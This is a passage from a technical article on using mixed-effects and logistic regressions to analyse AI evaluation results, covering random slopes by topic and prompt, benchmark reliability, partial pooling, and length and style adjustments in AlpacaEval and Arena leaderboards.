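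The data limit which slopes a regression can include. With only one answer per prompt at each checkpoint, *P*<sub>1</sub> is indistinguishable from noise, and lme4 will not fit it. A prompt also cannot have its own slope for the interaction of training and topic, because it belongs to only one topic. Barr and colleagues advised including random slopes for an interaction only if all its factors vary within the same prompt or participant. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) calls this guideline technically correct but inadequate. Readers could take it to mean that testing the interaction requires no prompt slopes. But the effect of training can still vary between prompts within a topic, and leaving out *P*<sub>1</sub> would make the differences between topics look too certain.

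For yes/no behaviours such as refusals, the left side becomes the log-odds of the probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + *S*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>0</sub> + (β<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>)*x*

`glmer(refused ~ x + (1 + x | topic) + (1 + x | prompt), family = binomial)`

There is no ε, because the randomness now lies in whether a prompt with a given probability of refusal actually gets one.

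The coefficients of this logistic version describe a typical prompt, which can differ greatly from the average over prompts. Suppose a typical prompt has log-odds of refusal of −4 before training (a refusal rate of 1.8%), and the prompts' intercepts have a standard deviation of 3. The average refusal rate is then about 12%, because the chatbot refuses a minority of prompts very often. If training adds 1 to every prompt's log-odds, the typical prompt's rate rises to 4.7% and the average to about 19%. To report the change in percentage points, the developer should calculate a rate for each prompt and average the rates, instead of converting β<sub>1</sub> directly.

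### Treating the tested items as the whole population

Suppose a psychologist tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, using ten nouns and ten verbs. With enough participants, the average times for the two sets will almost certainly differ significantly, because no two sets of words are equally easy. This difference is little evidence about nouns and verbs in general. An experimenter who generalises from it treats the chosen words as if they were the whole language rather than a sample of it, a mistake the psychologist Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

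Researchers responded by running two tests, one treating participants as a sample and the other treating words as a sample. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reported simulations in which either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. A single regression with random effects for both participants and words replaces the two tests.

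The same mistake is easy to make with topics. In the refusal example, the average change is 2 points. If we care only about these eight topics, the standard error of the average is 1.5 / √8, or 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 3.0. If the topics stand for all the subjects that users might raise, the standard error must also include the differences between topics. It then rises to 1.2 points, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. The training clearly raised refusals on these eight topics, but it may not have raised them on topics in general.

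*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, an AI model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST fitted mixed-effects regressions to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The regressions often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions about the data.

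More prompts do not solve the problem if the topics stay the same. The variance of the average change is

(between-topic variance) / (number of topics) + (variance within topics) / (total number of prompts)

With the developer's 3,200 prompts on eight topics, the standard error was 1.2 points. Infinitely many prompts on the same topics would lower it only to 1.1 points. Spreading the 3,200 prompts over 32 topics would lower it to 0.75.

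Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same pattern on leaderboards for AI agents. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. The researchers fitted logistic mixed-effects regressions to results from 22 benchmarks, then estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models:

reliability = M / (M + MT / *t* + MS / *s* + R / (*ts*))

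M is the variance between models, MT the variance of the model-by-task interaction, MS the variance of the model-by-scaffold interaction, and R the remaining variance. There are *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms but does not change MS / *s*. Of the benchmarks whose designs Hardy and colleagues list, most had only two scaffolds and none had more than three.

A reliability of 1 means the ranking has no error. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. These leaderboards are therefore more trustworthy for a company choosing a finished agent than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better. Spreading the same number of tasks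 over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of an overall ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

Topics do not always have to be random effects. A developer who cares about elections and medicine specifically can estimate the effect on each topic separately:

`lmer(y ~ x * topic + (1 + x | prompt))`

This regression generalizes to new prompts on the same topics. It provides no information about other topics and does not pull noisy estimates towards the average.

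### How many random slopes to include

A regression with several factors can have many random slopes, and statisticians disagree about how many to keep. Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" structure, which includes every random slope the design allows. They warn that regressions with only random intercepts can have extremely high false-positive rates when people or items differ in how they respond to a treatment. In their simulations, the maximal structure lost little power (the chance of detecting a real effect), even when the extra slopes were unnecessary.

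The main objection to a maximal regression is that the data often cannot support so many parameters. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that a design with three factors needs 90 parameters, and that the fitting algorithms often fail to converge or to reach a stable answer even for small designs. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that the cause is usually a regression too complex for the data rather than a fault in the software, and that such a regression can be impossible to interpret even when it converges.

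Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, measured the cost in a simulated experiment. Fifty participants responded to 20 items under two conditions, with an average response time of 2,000 milliseconds. The difference between the conditions was 25 milliseconds when they measured power and zero when they counted false positives. The effect did not vary between participants or items, so the random slopes were unnecessary. Over 10,000 simulations, the results were:

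| Random effects in the regression | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |
| Intercepts and slopes, uncorrelated | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| Intercepts and slopes, correlated (maximal) | 3.0% | 36.4% |

The maximal regression had a false positive rate below the intended 5% and missed more real effects. This was its worst case, however, since effects in practice almost always vary at least a little.

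Matuschek and colleagues then made the effect vary and used the data to choose the regression. They started with the maximal regression and removed one component at a time until the fit became significantly worse. To avoid removing too much, they used a significance threshold of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05. When the slopes varied little, with standard deviations up to about 40 milliseconds, this procedure had more power than the maximal regression, and its false-positive rate was not substantially higher than the maximal regression's worst rate. When the slopes varied a lot, the procedure almost always kept the maximal regression. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about cases where the variation in slopes is small and hard to detect.

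The dispute is mostly about how to test an average effect, but Matuschek and colleagues point out that the slopes can be interesting in themselves. For someone looking for context-specific effects, the variance of the topic slopes is the main result, so removing it to gain power would discard what they set out to measure.

If a regression does not converge, a developer can first remove the correlations between intercepts and slopes. In lme4, the double bar in `(1 + x || topic)` does this when *x* is numeric. It is best to choose the order of removal before seeing the results. In *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants' rule learning in many laboratories, the plan was to remove the slopes for interactions first, then those for laboratories, then those for participants, and the intercepts last. This order protects the average effect. A developer interested in differences between topics should keep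 the topic slopes as long as possible.

### Partial pooling

A regression with random slopes also gives an estimate for each topic. It pulls these estimates towards the average, and it pulls harder when a topic has less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. If the average and the spread are known, the share of a topic's deviation that remains is

weight = between-slice variance / (between-slice variance + squared standard error)

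Suppose the developer adds gardening to the eight topics and measures a 14-point rise in refusals on it, 12 points above the average rise. The standard deviation between topics is 3 points, so the between-slice variance is 9.

| Prompts about gardening | Standard error | Weight | Deviation after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 points | 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2 | +2.4 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8 | +9.6 points |

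With 25 prompts, a measured deviation of 12 points is more likely to be luck than a real difference four times the usual size, so the regression keeps only a fifth of it, compared with four fifths for 400 prompts. These figures assume a fixed spread of 3 points. Refitting with gardening included would increase the spread and reduce the shrinkage. Shrinkage also reduces real outliers, which is a risk when deciding which slice-specific effects to believe.

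The regression applies the same logic when it averages across topics, weighting each by 1 / (between-topic variance + squared standard error). A topic with 400 prompts therefore counts four times as much as one with 25, a compromise between equal weights and the 16 to 1 ratio that pooling all the answers would give. As the spread between topics increases, the weights become more equal, because extra prompts on one topic add little information about the others.

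*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HiBayES is a framework and software package from AISI for fitting such regressions to AI evaluations. The model answered 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated success rate of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated success rate of 84%. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The regression's overall estimate was midway between the two domains' rates, with an interval wide enough to include both. That width is appropriate with only two domains, since a third might have a very different rate.

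HiBayES uses Bayesian regressions, which start with a prior distribution over plausible values for each unknown and update it with the data. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as only mildly informative. But in this example, the prior puts the standard deviation between domains at around 0.1 in log-odds, or at most about 2.5 percentage points, while the two domains differed by about 1.8 in log-odds. With thousands of answers, the prior made little difference to the estimate for each domain. With only 20 answers per domain and a success rate near 50%, a standard deviation of 0.1 would shrink a domain's estimated deviation from the average to about 5% of what was observed. HiBayES is partly meant for such small tests, so users should check how much their results change under a wider prior.

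Another example compares the same model with GPT-4o, which did better on both a coding benchmark, DS-1000 (95% intervals of 47–53% against 34–40%), and a reading benchmark, BoolQ (80–83% against 75–78%). The gap was about 13 points on DS-1000 and 5 on BoolQ. It was also larger on DS-1000 in log-odds, at roughly 0.5 against 0.3, so this interaction is not just an effect of measuring the gap in percentage points.

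Luettgau and colleagues judge differences by whether such intervals overlap. If one interval lies completely inside the other, they conclude that the models perform equally well. This is risky, because an interval can be wide simply for lack of data. An interval from 20 to 80% contains one from 30 to 35%, but the models may still perform very differently. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is safer, or, for an interaction, for the difference between two differences. Analysts can then treat two effects as equal for practical purposes if the whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance.

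### Ten models and 107,083 words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff applied random effects to 74.9 million word ratings, about 5.4 million for each of 14 scales. They fitted a separate regression for every scale. In lme4 code, it has an intercept for each word, each model and each combination of the two:

`lmer(rating ~ 1 + (1 | word) + (1 | model) + (1 | word:model))`

On average, differences between words that were shared across models accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the model-by-word interaction accounted for 16.9%. The remaining half or so came from the models' general rating habits and from differences between repeated ratings.

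A variance estimate cannot be negative, so noise alone can produce a small positive interaction. To measure how small, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 datasets per scale, using the fitted values for words, models and noise but no interaction, and fitted the full regression to each. The false interactions accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance, while the smallest interaction in the real data, on the scale for how pleasant a word is, accounted for 4.8%. With this much data, chance is not a plausible explanation for the interactions they found.

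They also checked whether a model's peculiarities on different scales are related. For each model, they used its estimated interactions on 13 scales to predict its interactions on the remaining scale, then made the same prediction from the other models' interactions. A model's own interactions explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' interactions did. This helps to rule out the explanation that models differ only in how widely they spread their ratings. In that case, every model's deviations would follow the opinions all the models share, and another model's deviations would predict them about as well as its own. However, a model that misunderstands a rare word could also deviate on several scales at once, and most people would not call this individuality.

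### Seven models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages

Uppadhyay and colleagues used a larger set of random effects in *DEPART*. They gave each benchmark its own fixed effect and included known features of the languages, such as their script. They then estimated how much of the remaining variance came from each source. The standard deviations are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Source | Understanding: share | Understanding: SD | Reasoning: share | Reasoning: SD |
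|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 14.9 | 12.7% | 5.7 |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 6.1 | 46.3% | 11.9 |
| Model × language | 6.9% | 4.4 | 9.4% | 5.3 |
| Benchmark × language | 3.6% | 3.1 | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| Model's sensitivity to word splitting | 1.4% | 1.5 | 12.1% | 5.8 |
| Language, after known features | 1.5% | 1.7 | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Noise | 6.3% | 4.2 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

Shares can mislead because a source's share falls whenever another source grows. The standard deviation between models was much smaller on reasoning tasks than on understanding tasks, and the standard deviation of the interaction was about twice as large. The shares also depend on which models are in the panel. These models had between 3.5 billion and 122 billion parameters, and seven models of similar size would probably have differed less overall.

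The fifth row describes a random slope. Models split words into many more tokens in some languages than in others. Averaged over the seven models, the number of tokens per word had no clear effect on reasoning scores, so a regression with only an average effect would have suggested that word splitting does not matter. But the effects for individual models differed from the average by about 6 points for each standard deviation of tokens per word.

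No feature that the researchers measured can explain the model-by-language row. They suspect it reflects differences in training data, which developers often do not disclose. Testing this would require training models on different mixtures of languages and comparing them.

### All-or-nothing tasks

Ordinary logistic regressions assume that repeated attempts at a task behave like coin tosses with a fixed probability. Results for AI agents often vary more than this assumption allows. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and varied how much reasoning effort some of the models could use. On most tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about once in 500 tries.

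Giving each task its own intercept accounts for some of this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues also used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary around the regression's prediction. This gives repeated attempts less weight. If a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, the tenth attempt adds almost no information.

Ignoring the extra variation mostly affects the margins of error. Buran and Čadek (2026) fitted a beta-binomial regression to results from a mathematics competition and a test of tool use in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. The ranking of the agents barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A leaderboard can therefore have the right order and still understate the uncertainty in the gap between adjacent agents.

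A 2026 follow-up to HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical Bayesian regressions with three simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap. The cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole groups of related results, such as all the attempts at one task, and recalculates the estimate each time. On the agentic benchmark, the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates stable whether or not they are correct.

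### Few models and missing interactions

Most comparisons include many prompts but few models, which makes the variance between models hard to estimate. With seven models, even if we knew each one's average exactly, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. For the reasoning tasks in *DEPART*, where the estimate is 5.7 points, the interval would run from about 4 to 13 points, which includes the 11.9 points estimated for the benchmark-by-model interaction. The interaction is clearly large, but seven models are too few to be sure that it exceeds the general differences between models. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that the prior strongly shrinks their models' individual slopes, and that more models would help.

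With two checkpoints, estimating a variance between models makes no sense. The developer should treat the checkpoints as fixed, as in the code above, and let the effect vary by topic. The number of topics is then the main limit. With only three or four, the estimated spread between them will be very uncertain, and estimating each topic's effect separately may be more honest.

A regression can only estimate the interactions it includes. An earlier study of language disparities by Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) added up effects for language, task and model, with no interactions. As Uppadhyay and colleagues point out, such a regression can rank languages by difficulty, but it cannot show that a language is hard for one model and easy for another. Any such difference ends up in the noise term. A large noise term in an additive regression may therefore consist mostly of context-specific effects.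 If Kriegmair and Wulff had left out their interaction, its 16.9% would have looked like random variation between ratings.

Missing interactions can also inflate the main effects. In *DEPART*, a regression without interactions left an unexplained spread between languages of 3.5 points on understanding tasks. Adding interactions and two measures of how each model handles each language reduced the spread to 1.7 points. Some of what had looked like a general difference between languages was specific to particular models or benchmarks.

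Even a regression with many terms usually leaves out some interactions. *DEPART* has one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so an effect specific to all three counts as noise. Hardy and colleagues rarely had more than one attempt per combination of model, scaffold and task, so they could not separate the interaction of those three from chance either.

### Checks after fitting

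The first check is whether the algorithm converged. For Bayesian regressions, Luettgau and colleagues recommend running several independent chains of random samples and comparing them. The R-hat statistic should be close to 1, which means the chains agree. There should be few or no "divergences", which are warnings that the sampler could not follow the shape of the distribution. The plotted chains should look like "hairy caterpillars", with no slow drift.

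lme4's most common warning is of a singular fit, which means it estimated a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly −1 or +1. Matuschek and colleagues describe such correlations as nonsensical results of an overcomplicated regression. With few topics or noisy data, the estimated variance of the topic slopes can be zero even when training affected the topics differently.

Next, the developer should compare the regression with the data. The estimates for topics with many prompts should be close to the plain averages in the table. A larger gap may come from a coding mistake or a prior that is too narrow. Simulating new results from the fitted regression also helps. If the real data contain far more tasks with all successes or all failures than the simulations do, the regression needs a beta-binomial distribution or another source of variation.

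One can test whether topics differ by fitting the regression with and without the topic slopes and comparing the fit, or by simulating data without an interaction, as Kriegmair and Wulff did. Leaving out one topic or model at a time shows whether a single case is responsible for the result. Hardy and colleagues refitted their regression without each benchmark in turn, and also tried other priors and estimation methods. Predicting results for slices left out of the fit is a harder test. Uppadhyay and colleagues did this with a separate machine-learning method, predicting accuracy in held-out languages to within about 4 points on understanding tasks and 7 on reasoning tasks.

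Tests with few items need a second method for estimating the margin of error. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, with 84 answers to each, to study whether two models respond differently to how a prompt is framed. A standard logistic test of the interaction for harmful answers gave *p* = 0.025, while a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole items gave *p* = 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the 1,000 resamples. The bootstrap's *p*-value was higher because a few resamples had almost no variation in harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable.

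The study kept the standard test as its main result, which is defensible because the bootstrap is known to be unreliable with few groups and rare events. However, the standard test also relies on having many independent items, and the study had only 20. When two reasonable methods disagree this much, it is better to write more items and run the test again.

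## Separating length and style from the rest of a comparison

When people and language models judge which of two answers is better, both tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted ones. If training makes a chatbot's answers longer on every topic, as with checkpoint A, its win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer) may rise on every topic even though the content is no better. Splitting the results by topic would only confirm that the rise is broad. We have to include length in the regression to see how much of the rise comes from length.

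People can strongly prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that asks people to compare two models' answers during their ordinary conversations. An answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so these figures don't measure how much of the preference is bias.

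### The length adjustment in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test that was popular in 2024. It gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The judge and the baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change this number. They ran the same models with an instruction to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, with no extra instruction, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible:

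| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One line in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. The adjusted win rates, which vary much less, come from a logistic regression with three terms:

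log-odds that the judge prefers the model = (θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ × tanh(*d* / *s*) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) × γ<sub>x</sub>

The first term is the difference in strength between the tested model *m* and the baseline *b*. It is the same for every instruction.

In the second term, *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less as the difference in length grows, and eventually hardly matters at all. The coefficient φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length, and the regression estimates it separately for each tested model.

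The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. γ<sub>x</sub> measures how hard instruction *x* is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients measure how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. This is a restricted interaction between model and instruction, because all models share the same γ<sub>x</sub> and differ only in ψ. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ<sub>x</sub> once from many models together, then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change the existing scores.

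The adjusted win rate is calculated by setting *d* to zero, which removes the second term. The remaining log-odds are converted into a probability for each instruction, and the probabilities are averaged. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 40% against another, the second scores 60% against the first.

The adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in common, the improvement was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The Arena's voters also like long answers, so its ranking is a slightly odd standard for a test designed to ignore length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) later compared AlpacaEval with two versions of the Arena ranking. The adjustment raised the correlation with the ordinary ranking only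 from 0.944 to 0.953, but with a length-adjusted ranking from 0.917 to 0.969. Some of that agreement is expected because both adjustments work in much the same way.

### A win rate that falls below 50%

Suppose a judge compares checkpoint A with the current model. A's answers are 90 words longer on half the prompts and 30 words longer on the other half, so the mean difference is 60 words and the standard deviation is 30. Let the strength term be −0.2, which means A is slightly worse at equal length, and let φ be 0.8. We can leave out the difficulty term.

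| Prompts | Extra words | Strength term | Length term | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 90 | −0.2 | 0.8 × tanh(3) = 0.80 | 64.5% |
| Second half | 30 | −0.2 | 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 | 60.1% |
| All, raw | 60 | | | 62.3% |
| All, at equal length | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 45.0% |

A developer would release checkpoint A based on the raw win rate but keep the current model based on the adjusted rate.

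In practice, the developer would have to estimate the coefficients from these data, which are poorly suited to it. A's answers are longer on every prompt, so the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation to a case that never occurred. The only evidence about φ is the small gap between 64.5% and 60.1%. With 400 yes-or-no judgements in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted win rate would run from about 22% to 71%. The more uniformly a model's answers grow, the harder it is to separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

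A model's developer can also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the bad results then came from short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and removed them. The adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% and did not noticeably affect entries that had not been manipulated. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength first and only the remainder to length.

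### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains. LMSYS is the research group that ran the site at the time. The site's rankings come from a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four terms:

log-odds that A beats B = β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + γ<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>

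The four features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, the *z* for length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the style coefficients are the same for all models. This makes it easier to separate length from strength for a model whose answers are always long, because votes on other models also help to estimate the effect of length.

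Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, which is enough to turn an even chance into a 56% chance for each unit of *z*. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The choice of features also affected the rankings:

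| Rank | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In 2025, it also tried controlling for emojis and for the tone of the answers, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more neutral, rose. Llama's fall is not surprising, because LMArena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), which added that Meta should have made this clearer.

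Arena has since applied the method to biases unrelated to style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns were written by a model from the same company. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

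### When length carries content

A term for the answer's position on the screen is easy to justify, since position can't make an answer better. A length term is harder to justify because a longer answer is sometimes better for what it adds. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better. The regression counts such wins as an effect of length, so the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias.

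The raw win rate measures the total effect of switching models, including any effect that comes through a change in length. The adjusted win rate estimates the effect at a fixed length, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. For example, a new model might add a necessary 50-word safety warning to each medical answer, and judges might prefer its answers for that reason. The raw rate includes the benefit of the warnings, but the adjusted rate leaves out part or all of it.

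A company choosing which model to release will usually want the total effect, provided that its users share the judges' tastes. If the judge is a language model that favours longer answers more than the users do, the raw win rate will mislead the company. A researcher who wants to know whether training improved the model's answers or only padded them needs the effect at a fixed length, though that estimate may be too low.

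Even after adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was only 41.9% when it was prompted to be concise, compared with 50% without that instruction. The adjustment may have left some of the judge's bias in place, or the shorter answers may have omitted something useful. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Users of Scale AI's leaderboard similarly tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful work. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to fourth, and the version with extended thinking from second to seventh. But thinking takes time, so if thinking improves the answers, this control will also remove some of that improvement from the comparison.

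Experiments can isolate the effects of length and style better than regressions can. A tester can pad an answer without adding information, or shorten it without losing any, and see how often the judge's verdict changes. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason, but Arena's later analysis of tone was still observational.

### When the preference for length depends on the topic

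Both regressions also assume that a given difference in length has the same effect on every topic. If it doesn't, the adjustment can create a context-specific effect where there is none. Suppose judges prefer longer answers about medicine but don't care about length in answers about cooking, and a new model's answers are longer on both topics but otherwise no better or worse. The length coefficient is 1 for medicine and 0 for cooking, and the length difference *z* is 0.8 on both. A single coefficient for all topics, estimated from votes on many models, would be about 0.5.

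| Win rate | Cooking | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 50% | 69% |
| Adjusted with one length coefficient | 40% | 60% |
| Adjusted with a coefficient for each topic | 50% | 50% |

With one coefficient for both topics, the new model seems to have become worse at cooking and better at medicine, because the adjustment subtracts too much for cooking and too little for medicine.

To check for this, we can let both the model's advantage and the effect of length vary by topic *t*:

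log-odds that the new model wins = θ + θ<sub>t</sub> + (φ + φ<sub>t</sub>) × *z*

The φ<sub>t</sub> are the length-by-topic terms. If the regression fits clearly better with them, one length coefficient for all topics is not enough. The regression also needs the θ<sub>t</sub>, because otherwise a real advantage on a topic where the model also writes more could look like a stronger preference for length. With many topics, both sets of terms can be random slopes. Each topic needs prompts with a range of length differences, or the two kinds of effect will again be impossible to separate.

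Style preferences seem to vary by context. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and stopped applying style control to its search ranking by default while it studied the difference. The tone users prefer also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed if it is polite.

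Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, studied the question in reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and then score a chatbot's answers during its training. They argue that people want detail for some questions and a short, direct reply for others. Their reward model therefore has separate scores for quality and length, and a third component reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

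reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt × length score)

They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with two existing methods that reduce the influence of length on all prompts alike:

| Reward model | Errors, "length-neutral" pairs | Errors, "length-sensitive" pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Balanced training data | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.1% |
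| Length separated from quality | 39.1% | 45.1% | 57.9% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 46.6% | 30.5% | 63.2% |

The uniform methods made fewer errors on one kind of pair, more on the other, and more overall. However, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by the question. If the "length-sensitive" pairs are those in which people chose the longer answer, any reward model that gives less weight to length will do worse on them, whatever the questions are about. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the preference depends on the topic.

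A second analysis used posts from forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. It is more useful because the forum does not depend on which answer people preferred. The correlation between length and people's ratings differed between forums. To measure how much each reward model relied on length, Bu and colleagues lengthened the better answer and shortened the worse one, then did the opposite, and compared the model's accuracy in the two cases. The new model's reliance on length followed the human pattern more closely than did the reliance of the ordinary model or the model that separated length from quality. The human correlations may still reflect content as well as taste, since a good legal answer may need more words.

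The new reward model also produced a better chatbot. GPT-4o compared this chatbot's answers with those of a chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model. It preferred the new chatbot's answers in 37% of comparisons and the other's in 28%, and the rest were ties. The new chatbot's answers were 13% shorter on average, so GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers can't explain the result.

### Correcting a reward model after training

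Huang and colleagues remove length bias from a reward model without retraining it. They assume each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length. They fit a smooth curve to the rewards of many answers to find the typical reward at each length, then use this as their estimate of the bias and subtract it from each answer's reward.

Suppose answers of about 400 words get an average reward of 2.0, and answers of about 200 words get 1.5. One 400-word answer scores 2.3, and the 200-word answer it is compared with scores 2.0. The correction subtracts the average reward for each length, which leaves 0.3 and 0.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

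The best version of the method raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The worst result was a loss of about one point. But the shorter answer is the correct choice 60% of the time on this test. Any method that weakens a preference for long answers therefore has an advantage, and Huang and colleagues got the best average results by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias.

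Huang and colleagues also tested the correction in training. When they trained Llama 3 8B with one uncorrected reward model, its average answer grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters. With the corrected rewards, the average was 1,867 characters, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% without the correction.

The correction relies on the assumption that longer answers are no better, on average, than shorter ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be reasonable for a general set of prompts but false for a subset, such as prompts that all ask for concise answers. The method subtracts the same amount from a 400-word legal explanation as from a 400-word reply to a request for a one-line definition. Huang and colleagues suggest multiplying the correction by a constant that the user can adjust. A developer with enough data could choose a different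 constant for each topic, which would serve the same purpose as the length-by-topic terms above.

### The advantage that remains

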